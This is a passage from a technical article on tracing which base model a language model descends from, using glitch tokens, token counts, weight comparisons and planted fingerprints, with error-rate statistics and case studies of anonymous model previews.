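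The guess was correct. XAGI Labs reported that Zhipu had revealed Pony Alpha to be GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters (weights), compared with 355 billion in GLM-4.5. Because of this size difference, GLM-5 can't simply be a tuned version of GLM-4.5, even though their tokenizers are similar.

### Ox Alpha and a misleading glitch-token clue

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026. KOCPC's *Anonymous model "牛來" Ox Alpha appears on OpenRouter* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher known as dax gave 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3. Each prompt used exactly 75 more tokens in Ox Alpha. In one example from 凤凰网's *匿名牛来大模型被扒出智谱血缘，也有人怀疑Cursor拿开源GLM训的* (2026), a text used 68 tokens in GLM-5.3 and 143 in Ox Alpha. Hidden instructions of a fixed length would produce this constant surplus.

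A larger comparison gave 50 matches out of 50 for GLM-5.3, 18 for Xiaomi's MiMo, 11 for Google's Gemini and nine each for DeepSeek and Kimi. These figures are second-hand, and Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) lists them as unverified.

The evidence closest to a glitch-token test pointed to MiMo instead. *神秘「牛來」模型一夜爆紅 Ox Alpha 身份成謎多方起底* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the results of a few tests with "dirty tokens" matched known flaws in MiMo. Other coverage connected such errors with Qwen and with GLM itself. The unwire.hk article gives neither the strings nor the answers, so readers can't check from it whether the models failed in the same way or only on the same strings. Chinese developers may well build their vocabularies from similar web pages, which could make the same junk phrases under-trained tokens in several unrelated models.

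When users tried to switch off Ox Alpha's reasoning mode, they got error 1210 with the same wording as in GLM-5.3's official interface. Four test videos used as many tokens in Ox Alpha as in GLM-5V-Turbo, Z.ai's model for images and video. Ox Alpha did not accept audio. KOCPC thought this ruled out MiMo, which accepts it, but a company can easily leave audio out of a preview.

The token counts could not show who had made Ox Alpha. 凤凰网 reports a suspicion that Cursor, which makes programming software, had trained it from GLM's open weights. Such a model would have GLM's tokenizer, but so would one that Z.ai had trained from scratch. The error messages were evidence against Cursor, at least if it was running the model on its own servers. A careful glitch-token test could have checked more directly whether Ox Alpha came from GLM's open weights, by comparing its wrong answers with those of the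 open GLM models.

On 26 August, Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) described the new model as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha". KOCPC had reported a widespread belief that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3 with image and video input added, which was the right family but not quite the right model. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, compares GLM-5.3-Flash with GLM-5.2 and finds 320 billion parameters instead of 744 billion, and a different design for most of the attention layers. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) cites a training collection of 30 trillion tokens. These details suggest that GLM-5.3-Flash was pretrained separately, even though its tokenizer had matched GLM-5.3's on every reported string.

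Anonymous previews are useful for testing methods mainly because the developer usually identifies the model fairly soon. A tester can publish a prediction before then, whereas janus already knew the expected answer for two of the strongest matches. unwire.hk lists four earlier previews whose developers came forward after about five days, eight days, two weeks and nine weeks. But developers usually confirm only a name, and checking a prediction about lineage also requires knowing which weights they started from.

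## Deciding whether a match is real

A comparison always ranks one candidate first, even if the tested model descends from none of them. A tester therefore needs a rule for deciding when the top candidate counts as a match. The tester also needs to know how often that rule names the wrong base (a false match) or overlooks the right one (a missed match).

Nobody seems to have published such error rates for natural glitch tokens. *LLMmap* (2024), which presents a tool that identifies chatbots from their answers to eight questions, mentions glitch tokens as a promising addition but doesn't test them and calls their robustness "uncertain". *UTF* (2024) gives success rates for under-trained tokens, but only for fingerprints that an owner trains into a model. Researchers have measured error rates for several related tests, and a glitch-token test is likely to run into the same problems.

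### A procedure fixed in advance

Most of the known mistakes are avoidable if the tester settles the following steps before sending the first request to the tested model.

1. Write down the tokens, the exact prompts, the number of repeats and the score a candidate must reach.
2. Add several control models that use the candidates' tokenizer but can't be the base, for example because they came out after the tested model.
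3. For each token, record the tested model's wrong answer and find the candidate or control that gives this answer the highest probability. That model wins the token.
4. Name a candidate only if it reaches the required score and clearly beats every control. Otherwise, answer "none of these".
5. Try the whole rule on models of known descent, leaving out any that helped to set the required score.
6. List unusable measurements separately, such as requests that the service refused. They are not evidence against a candidate.

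The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same short pieces of ordinary text, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and count how often both continue with the same token. Heavy fine-tuning lowers the agreement between a model and its true base, so no fixed percentage proves descent. The test therefore reports a match only if the tested model agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with each of the controls.

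Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the pairs the test identified as a model and its descendant, 90% to 95% were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true pairs.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on 16 other sets of models, each consisting of a base and its descendants. The test missed 14 of 160 true pairs and gave one false match in 2,400 comparisons between a descendant and a wrong base. These results are encouraging, but every wrong base came from a different family, and it is harder to tell a base from its close relatives.

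### What 12 wins out of 20 are worth

Suppose a tester has five candidates and 20 tokens, and the tested model descends from none of the five. If every candidate is equally likely to win each token, and the tokens are independent, any particular candidate has a one-in-five chance each time. The probability that it wins at least 12 tokens is

P(12 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0001

The sum runs over k from 12 to 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of 20. The sum comes to about one in 10,000, which is the probability that a wrong base would win 12 or more tokens by chance. This figure applies only if the tester named the suspected base beforehand. A tester who would have accepted any of the five bases has to multiply it by five, which gives about one in 2,000.

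Li and colleagues found that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to lie close together, so the tokens are not independent. If five tokens have almost the same embedding, the tested model will tend to give all five the same wrong answer. A candidate that happens to tend to give that answer too then wins five tokens through a single coincidence.

The effect on the odds is large. The table assumes that tokens in the same group always have the same winner, and again requires at least 12 wins out of 20.

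| How the 20 tokens behave | Independent results | Groups a candidate must win | Chance for one named wrong base | Chance for any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all independent | 20 | 12 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 2,000 |
| in pairs | 10 | 6 | 1 in 157 | 1 in 31 |
| in groups of five | 4 | 3 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 7 |

Some real tokens will be nearly identical and others only loosely related, so nobody can tell from the table which row applies.

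The assumption of equal chances is doubtful too. Some models may give more probability than others to the kind of word that turns up as a wrong answer. A candidate that wins 35% of tokens regardless of the tested model would win at least 12 out of 20 in about one in 50 tests. This may have happened in the GPT-3 experiment described in EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, where babbage came first for three of the seven tuned models but was the expected base of only one.

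The tester can address both problems by running the complete test on models known to be unrelated to the candidates and counting how often any candidate reaches 12. That count includes the effects of similar tokens and of candidates that win too easily, so it is a better guide than the formula.

### A perfect threshold that failed on new pairs

A required score can look excellent on the models the tester used to choose it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It examines whether token counts, the clue that helped identify Pony Alpha, can show that two models belong to the same family.

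Chen sent 30 texts to both models in each of 24 pairs, three times over, and compared the token counts that the services reported. For each text, Chen subtracted one model's count from the other's. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference:

score = texts with the most common difference / texts with a valid count from both models

A constant surplus, like Ox Alpha's 75 tokens over GLM-5.3, gives a score of 1.

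Chen used the first 12 pairs to set a threshold. The six pairs from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1.00 and the six unrelated pairs between 0.27 and 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups. But one pair of Qwen3 models scored between 0.67 and 1.00 across repeats, so a single run could have missed the match.

Chen then froze the threshold and tested the other 12 pairs. Only six gave usable results in all three repeats. Of these, the test rejected both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four related ones. It missed Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. Undated versions of the same two DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 in the first half and helped to set the threshold. The tokenizer, the hidden instructions or the way the service counts tokens may have changed, but Chen's data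 can't show which.

With so few pairs, the percentages mean little on their own. Chen therefore reports 95% Wilson intervals, which give the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate in n cases and z is 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The test recognised two of the four related pairs, which gives a confidence interval of 15% to 85% for its true recognition rate, so it might recognise most related pairs or few of them. It correctly rejected both unrelated pairs, but the interval for correct rejections runs from 34% to 100%, so the true rate of false matches could still be as high as two in three.

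Larger samples narrow the confidence interval, but slowly. If a test recognised 36 of 40 related pairs, the 95% interval for its recognition rate would still run from 77% to 96%. To show with 95% confidence that false matches occur in fewer than 1% of comparisons, a tester needs about 300 independent unrelated pairs with no false matches, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Chen got no usable data for the other six pairs because of rate limits, data-policy restrictions and services that left the token counts out of their replies. Four of the six were unrelated pairs, so counting missing data as a mismatch would have raised the number of correct results on unrelated pairs from two out of two to six out of six. A glitch-token test can go wrong in the same way if the tester counts a blocked or empty answer as a failure to repeat the token.

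Chen based the "same family" labels on product names rather than evidence about weights. Two models with the same name and version number may come from separate pretraining runs, so the two misses are not necessarily failures to recognise shared descent.

### Close relatives and models trained on the same data

A match can be far stronger than chance and still point to the wrong model. The best evidence for this comes from *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which takes almost the opposite approach to a glitch-token test. It uses 250 ordinary prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and discards glitch tokens, which it defines as tokens whose output embeddings have unusually large or small norms.

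For each prompt, the method takes the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely, read from a layer near the output. The overlap between two models' lists is the number of strings on both lists divided by the number of different strings across the two. If two lists of 20 have 12 strings in common, there are 28 different strings and the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. The final score is the average overlap over all prompts.

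If two models have the same vocabulary, their lists overlap somewhat whatever the prompt. To correct for this, Wu, Zhao and Chen also compare one model's list for one prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, and subtract that overlap from the same-prompt overlap. Their main comparison covers 32 models with documented relationships.

| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | After correction |
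|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Distilled model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different sizes in one model series | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on the same text in the same order but share no weights. They resemble each other more than the models in the second row resemble their own bases. After the correction the difference is only 0.02, and each row includes only three pairs, so the order of the rows could easily change with more data. But it seems clear that shared data can produce as much similarity as inherited weights.

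The second row is also a hard case, because it consists of DeepSeek's distilled r1 models. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can stay much closer to its base. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B had an overlap of 0.81 with its base, the highest of any pair.

Models trained on the same data can be similar even when they have different tokenizers and developers. Another company, Cerebras, trained its GPT models on the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, but with a different tokenizer. Their corrected overlap with Pythia, measured at the output, was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

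Wu, Zhao and Chen also tried to find the bases of five distilled models by ranking 33 other models for each.

| Distilled model | First | Second | True base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | second |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | second |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | R1-Qwen-14B (0.24) | first |
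| R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | second |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | second |

The true base ranked first in only one of the five cases and second in the other four, so naming the top-ranked model would have been wrong four times. The one success is impressive because the method picked the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 over DeepSeek's own closely related models, while a guess based on tokenizer and size would have picked the wrong Qwen model.

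How much such an error matters depends on the case. For R1-Llama-8B, the top match was a sibling, which would matter to a safety auditor but not much to someone enforcing Meta's licence. For R1-Qwen-14B, the top match was another DeepSeek model with a different Qwen base. Both were trained on the same teacher's answers, which may have made them look more alike than their descent alone would. Qwen3-0.6B has less than half as many parameters as R1-Qwen-1.5B, so comparing their sizes would have ruled it out as the base.

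Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. *LLMmap* lists 14 models that gave the wrong model, family or company when asked what they were. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and openchat_3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT. This usually happened because developers had trained the models on text generated by OpenAI's models. These answers may reveal something about the training data, but they are weak evidence about inherited weights.

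These results do not transfer directly to glitch tokens. Models trained on the same text tend to fail on the same tokens, but their wrong answers could still differ because the models started from different random weights. If so, comparing wrong answers would be better than TokenPrint at showing whether one model inherited another's weights or was only trained on the same data, but nobody seems to have tested this.

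### When the true base is not among the candidates

Many identification methods assume that the true base is on the tester's list, which is false if a company started from an unreleased model. *LLMmap* calls these methods closed-set because they only choose among known models, whereas an open-set method must also recognise when a model is new.

Wu, Zhao and Chen simulated a missing base by removing the true one from the candidates. In all five cases, another model from the same developer as one of the close relatives then ranked first. They next removed the close relatives, including siblings and the other distilled models. The highest score was then less than 1.01 times the second-highest in four of the five cases, and 1.09 times in the fifth.

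A tiny lead may therefore mean that no close relative is in the list. But R1-Qwen-32B's top candidate led by a factor of only about 1.02 with the true base still in the list. A rule strict enough to reject the lead of 1.09 would also have rejected this result, where the top two candidates were a sibling and the true base. Wu, Zhao and Chen did not set a cut-off for "none of these" because they would need a separate set of models to test it.

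Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, measured how well such a cut-off works, using a method that needs only text. They send 20 prompts, collect four answers to each and convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They then compare the spread of answers with stored answers from known models and choose the closest model.

Repeated answers are necessary because services often use an unknown temperature. In one measurement, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's results about as much as replacing it with another model from the same family. Hu, Yu and colleagues therefore store references for each model at eight settings. In their experiment with 115 candidates, the closest reference belonged to the right model 81.3% of the time (random guessing would get 0.9%), but the candidates always included the right model.

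A separate experiment with 30 models repeatedly left six out to test whether the method would reject them. A simple rule rejected any model that was too far from all the references. A more elaborate filter also used the best match's lead over the runner-up, the agreement between prompts and similar clues. It was trained on examples in which the right model was missing.

| Share of known models the rule should accept | Unknown models accepted by distance alone | Unknown models accepted by the trained filter | Known models rejected by the trained filter |
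|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83.5% | 52.2% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 75.8% | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 65.8% | 18.3% | 15.5% |

Distance alone was a poor guide, because an unknown model was usually close to something on the list. The trained filter did much better, but at its most lenient setting it still matched about half of the unknown models to a listed one. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, so the choice depends on how the result will be used. An accusation of copying calls for a stricter setting than a search for models to examine further.

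Hu, Yu and colleagues also tried the method on 86 live services. It was wrong in 68 of 516 tests, but in 63 of those the result was another model from the right family. Mix-ups between versions of GLM accounted for 37 of the errors. A report on a match should therefore give the family and the exact model as separate conclusions, usually with more confidence in the family.

### Checking the test against open weights

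To measure the error rates of glitch-token matching, a tester needs models whose base models are known for certain. Developers' descriptions and product names help, but they can be incomplete or wrong. When the weights of both the tuned model and its suspected base are public, comparing them directly gives much stronger evidence.

Subtracting one set of weights from the other works in easy cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses a method that also works if someone has shuffled a model's internal units, which reorders the weights without changing the model's answers. In the simplest case, each block of a model contains one matrix that multiplies the incoming vector and another that produces a correction to add to it. The method multiplies these two matrices to get a square matrix M.

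In trained models, M tends to have a strong component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This happens in unrelated models too, so it is no evidence of descent. Thakur and Khoury remove it:

R = M − (sum of M's diagonal / d) × I

Here, d is the number of rows in M and I is the identity matrix. The score is the average cosine similarity between the remaining matrices R of corresponding blocks in the two models. It is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

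They applied this to Meta's Llama 2 7B, three of its descendants and seven independently trained models of the same design. The chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama 2, scored 0.996. CodeLlama scored 0.336 because Meta had continued its pretraining extensively. The highest score among the seven independent models was 0.0004.

The gap is enormous, but a comparison with seven models supports only a modest statistical claim. If an eighth model were also independent and otherwise comparable, it would have a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. In general, with n independent models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), however large the gap is.

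The method can also distinguish a model that inherited another model's weights from one that learned to imitate it, which is difficult to do by comparing their answers. In an experiment with small GPT-2-style models, those trained on another model's outputs scored about 0.002, no higher than independent models. The lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, after the researchers had removed 70% of its weights. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't be used on a closed model.

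The score is the same in both directions, so it also can't distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. Li, Zeng and colleagues address this by adding a third model from the same family. For example, if each model had only two weights, the parent could be at (0, 0), and fine-tuning could move one child to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are closer, with a cosine of 0.71. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the directions to the other two differ most.

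In 16 families with 176 models, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of known parent–child pairs. Distinguishing these pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with an average accuracy of 82.4% across the two types. The relationships used to check the results came from public descriptions of the models, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in those descriptions. Siblings remain a source of mistakes even with full access to the weights, and a test that uses only text is unlikely to do better.

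With these tools, someone could measure the missing error rates for the glitch-token test. They would collect open base models and their instruction-tuned versions, use the weights to confirm which base each tuned model came from, and then run the test as if the tuned models were closed. Some trials should leave the true base out of the candidates, and others should include its siblings.

Models with the same training data but different starting weights would make especially useful controls. Hu and colleagues tested 115 models, including 17 versions of two small Pythia models trained from different random seeds. If these versions give different wrong answers to the same glitch tokens, a shared wrong answer is good evidence of inherited weights. If they mostly give the same wrong answers, even many matches may only show that two models learned from the same text.

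## How the signal is lost or hidden, and tests built to last longer

A model can descend from a candidate base and still repeat every test string correctly. Its developer may have trained the tokens further, changed the vocabulary, or added a fix that stops the tokens from reaching the model. These changes leave different traces, and a tester who knows them can tell whether a negative result is evidence against descent or only shows that the test no longer works.

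### Further pretraining

Some developers continue pretraining a model on new text before they tune it, often to teach it a language or a specialist field. This text can run to billions of tokens, so it is far more likely than a few thousand instruction examples to contain a test token. The Nemotron run on Telugu text showed that one occurrence can be enough for a token's embedding to recover.

Further training therefore erases the signal unevenly. If a company continues pretraining on medical journals, the model may learn to handle fragments of Latin words but keep failing on labels from shopping websites, because no journal contains them. Sorting the test strings by origin (program code, web shops, particular languages) helps show whether the expected failures are missing from only one group. That pattern is only a hint that the models are related, because an unrelated model trained on a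 lot of medical text could show it too.

Long further pretraining can also change the wrong answers, because it alters the layers that turn an under-trained token's unusual vector into a reply. Thakur and Khoury's comparison showed much larger weight changes in CodeLlama than in the chat version of Llama 2. A heavily retrained descendant may fail on the expected strings but give unfamiliar answers. An unrelated model with the same vocabulary may do the same, and a test that uses only text cannot reliably tell them apart.

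### New and extended vocabularies

Inherited under-trained tokens can survive when a developer adds tokens to a vocabulary, as " febbra" did in Rakuten 7B, the Japanese model built on Mistral 7B. An under-trained token among the added ones could help identify a model made from Rakuten 7B, but it is not evidence about Mistral. A test of descent from Mistral should use strings from the part of the vocabulary that Rakuten 7B and Mistral 7B share.

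Replacing the whole vocabulary does more damage to the signal, because the new tokenizer splits the old test strings differently and the model never receives the tokens that the base had trouble with. An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives an idea of how much the splitting alone matters. They left the weights of two models unchanged and deleted the last merge rule of every known glitch token from the tokenizers. Afterward, 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B passed all three tests (repeating, spelling and counting).

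But other strings began to fail, because tokens share merge rules. "Infrastructure" is a normal token in Qwen3.8-27B, and its tokenizer builds it from "rastructure", a glitch token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the model received "Infrastructure" in three pieces and no longer handled it correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, 9.73% of the normal tokens began to fail. Of the roughly 24,250 strings that failed after the change, only about 13,900 had failed before it. The same weights can therefore produce very different lists, so a mismatch between lists is poor evidence against shared descent unless the tokenizers are the same.

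Token counts can reveal a new vocabulary. If a service bills a different number of tokens for the test strings than the candidate's tokenizer predicts, the strings probably never reached the model as the intended tokens. The tester should then record the glitch-token result as unusable, not as a mismatch.

### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine several models into one, most simply by averaging each weight. They usually choose models with a common base, since the weights of independently trained models don't correspond to one another. Suppose a developer averages two such models, and a token occurs in neither model's fine-tuning text. If the models have kept 99.4% and 99.0% of the base's input embedding for that token, the average is 99.2% of the original vector, which a model with untied embeddings would process in practically the same way.

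By this reasoning, a merged model should keep the failures that all its parents share, though it could produce a different wrong word. For example, a merge of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could output either "disperse" or "distribute". The tester might still recognise the base model but not the immediate parents.

Merging is more likely to remove a fingerprint that an owner has trained into only one of the parent models. Averaging that parent with a sibling that lacks the fingerprint halves the weight changes that produce the secret answer, so the merged model may no longer give it.

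### A provider's patch

In February 2023, ChatGPT showed both drifting answers and an apparent repair. Its replies to individual tokens, such as " Smartstocks", changed first. On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins reported an apparent patch that affected ChatGPT more broadly but did not fix davinci-instruct-beta.

If failures on many strings disappear at about the same time, but related models from the same company still have them, the provider has probably patched them. The base model hasn't changed, so the tester can rely on dated records from before the patch, or on an earlier release if the service still offers one. The tester can also try obscure strings, because a provider that worked from Rumbelow and Watkins's published list could easily miss others.

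How OpenAI made the change is unclear. One possible method is to train the model on correct repetitions, which Zhang and colleagues tried on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 3,000 questions and answers. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. A developer who hides a model's origin this way may therefore badly damage the model, though mixing the repetitions with other training examples would probably prevent much of the damage.

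### Repairs that work around the tokens

GlitchPatch, the repair method of Tang and colleagues, changes how text is split into tokens without changing the model. It first looks for ways to split each known glitch token into normal ones. It tries up to eight promising splits in complete prompts and saves the best one only if the model passes further tests with it. When a user's message later contains the glitch token, GlitchPatch replaces it with the saved split, so the model receives the same text without the glitch token.

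On ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the tokens on which the models failed any of the three tasks. The more relevant figure for identification is 82.24%, the average for tokens the models failed to repeat. Suppose a tester has 20 strings, each with an independent 82% chance of repair. On average, three or four would still fail. A tester who required at least 12 failures for a match would almost always miss the true base, since the chance of that many is only about one in 30,000. But these rates cover a broad class of glitch tokens, and the strictly under-trained ones may be easier or harder to repair.

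The glitch tokens that GlitchPatch fails to repair can still be informative. Of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, GlitchPatch saved a replacement for 89.2% and repaired 87.5%. Most of the unrepaired tokens therefore had no replacement and reached the model unchanged, so they should still produce their original wrong answers. About 5% of the glitch tokens cannot be split into other tokens.

Billing may also reveal the repair. GlitchPatch can replace one token with as many as nine, so a service that counts tokens after the replacement would bill a repaired string for more tokens than the public tokenizer produces. However, a service could just as well count them before the replacement.

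GlitchProber, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, also includes a repair that changes the model's activations. It first finds which internal units are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens and which are active for none of them. When the model reads a glitch token, the tool strengthens the first group and weakens the second. In Llama 2 7B it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

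Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.06% across five models, ranging from 37.60% for Mistral 7B to 62.58% for Llama 2 7B. Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten mostly newer models and measured only 24.63%. Their result barely changed when they counted just repetition failures. Even at a repair rate of 50.06%, about 10 of 20 test strings would still fail.

Tang and colleagues also tested two repairs that modify or add weights. The last column of the table is inferred from where each repair takes place.

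| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | If someone copies only the original weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations during use | 24.63% | the oddities return |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings of the glitch tokens | 58.39% | the repair stays |
| GlitchCleaner | a small added LoRA module | 70.73% | the oddities return |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens that the model receives | 85.10% | the oddities return |

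GlitchEdit mixes each glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. This would hide the glitch tokens in a text-only test but could make them obvious in a comparison of weights, because only a few thousand embeddings would differ sharply from the base model's.

All four methods are meant to make models more reliable, so a provider could remove much of the fingerprint without trying to hide where its model came from. The percentages measure how many tokens were repaired, not how often attempts to identify a model failed.

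### RAFP: a search for improbable prompts

A tester can avoid depending on a few odd tokens by using whole prompts that hardly anyone would write. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches an open base model for such prompts and keeps those whose answers the model's descendants are likely to share. The published example is a jumble of word fragments in several scripts. The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and has four steps.

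1. Pick the first few tokens of a prompt at random. Let the model continue it, but at each step choose among the tokens that it considers least likely. A finished prompt has 32 tokens.
2. Record the model's most probable response, which is nine tokens long.
3. Replace tokens in the prompt one at a time to make this response more probable. A technique called Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements.
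4. Optimise the prompt for several fine-tuned versions of the base and several system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Run the search 20 times, and accept a candidate only if it succeeds in repeated runs.

In the fourth step, the quantity to maximise is

total = sum of log p(response | system prompt, fingerprint prompt)

where the sum runs over all the model versions and system prompts. A prompt that works only on the untouched base will score badly.

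Tsai and colleagues explain the expected stability in much the same way as the persistence of glitch tokens: fine-tuning examples rarely resemble these prompts and so give little direct reason to change the response. They also derive a limit on how far the response's log-probability can move in one training step:

change ≤ η × L² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)) + smaller terms

Here η is the learning rate, L the largest possible gradient length, ρ the share of fine-tuning prompts that are equally rare, n the number of examples in the step, and δ the accepted risk that the limit doesn't hold.

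If ρ is 0.001, n is 128 and δ is 0.05, the bracket comes to about 0.24, of which the rare examples contribute only 0.001. Nearly all the rest depends on an assumption that Tsai and colleagues do not prove, that ordinary examples push the response up about as often as down. The formula also covers only a single step, while fine-tuning takes many, so their experiments are better evidence.

They made fingerprints for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned each model separately on each of five instruction or conversation datasets. The percentages below are the share of fingerprint prompts, normally ten per base model, that produced the expected response.

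| Test | Expected responses |
|---|---|
| Unmodified base models | 100% for all four |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92% for Llama 2 13B, 100% for the other three |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 100% for all four |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning in a row (Llama 2 7B) | 100% |
| Five prompt templates on a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 70% to 100% |
| Nine published descendants of Llama 2 7B | 20% to 100%, average 60% |
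| Five unrelated published models | 0% |

The main results list 93.33% for the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, which is the average with the unmodified model included. The five fine-tuned versions alone average 92%.

Random sampling had little effect up to a temperature of 0.7. Storing the weights with 16 or 8 bits per number also left most fingerprints intact. With 4 bits, the share left intact fell considerably, but so did the model's general ability.

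The rates are much lower for the published descendants, which are the most realistic test. Meditron, a medical model, gave only two of the ten expected responses, while a Japanese version of Llama 2 gave all ten. Optimising for several model versions helped. When Tsai and colleagues searched with the base model alone, five of the nine descendants gave none of the expected responses.

Two matches out of ten can still be good evidence, because an unrelated model is unlikely to produce the same nine tokens by accident. If it chose each token at random from 2,000 possibilities, the chance would be one in 2,000⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. Real models don't choose tokens this way, so two of them might well answer gibberish with the same stock phrase. The observed false-match rate of zero comes from only five models, so the true rate could be as high as 43% by the interval Chen used for token counts.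 None of the five shares weights with Llama 2 through a common ancestor, so the test doesn't show whether RAFP can tell a model's parent from its sibling.

RAFP can help an outsider as well as an owner, since anyone with a base model's weights can run the search. The search needs far more computation than asking a model to repeat a glitch token, and the prompts it produces are easy to block. Tsai and colleagues tried a filter that rejects text the model predicts less well than it predicts 95% of ordinary user prompts, and it stopped every fingerprint. When they made the search favour more natural prompts, the filter stopped 20%, but the rate of expected responses fell to 90% on the base model and 80% after fine-tuning. An otherwise normal question with a single glitch token may pass such a filter more easily.

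### UTF: a secret pair made of under-trained tokens

An owner who still controls a model can train a fingerprint into it. The method in *UTF* uses under-trained tokens because the model has learned little about them for the new training to disturb. It finds these tokens with a version of Land and Bartolo's ranking, strings together 11 to 15 of them as a secret input, and picks another five as the output. The owner then trains the whole model on copies of this one pair for 30 epochs (passes through the data). To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret input and checks whether it returns the five output tokens.

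The experiment covered four tuned models of about 7 billion parameters, with one pair in each. All four learned their pair.

| Model | Random inputs that did not draw the secret output | Training time | Time with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 94.4% | 6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Vicuna 7B | 97.2% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AmberChat | 100% | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 100% | 26 minutes | 50 minutes |

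*UTF* calls the first of these percentages reliability. Each figure comes from 500 random inputs, so 94.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat means that about 28 of them also produced the secret output. For Vicuna the number was 14. These inputs were random strings of 11 to 15 tokens, not normal questions, so an ordinary user would probably never notice. Someone looking for the fingerprint probably would notice, because 100 such strings have a 99.7% chance of producing the secret output at least once on the Llama model. After seeing the same five strange tokens a few times, that person could block them.

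These accidental responses came from models that contained the fingerprint, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model. An unmarked model hasn't been trained to produce five under-trained tokens in the right order, and its output embeddings make those tokens very unlikely.

The choice of tokens seems to matter. With tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, Vicuna and Gemma failed to learn the pair. Llama 2 7B Chat learned it but then gave the secret output for more than 92% of random inputs.

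To test whether the pair would last, the *UTF* experiment fine-tuned the marked Llama 2 7B Chat on four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), Dolly (15,000 instructions), ShareGPT (100,000 conversations) and Aya (200,000 multilingual examples). The pair survived each time. *UTF* reports this as 100%, but with one pair per model each result could only be 0% or 100%, so the evidence is four successes. *UTF* also reports that the pairs in Vicuna and AmberChat survived, but it gives no figures for them and no survival result for Gemma.

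Planted fingerprints don't always last this well. Tsai and colleagues tested the earlier method from the table, which doesn't rely on under-trained tokens, and found that between 50% and 68% of its fingerprints remained after fine-tuning.

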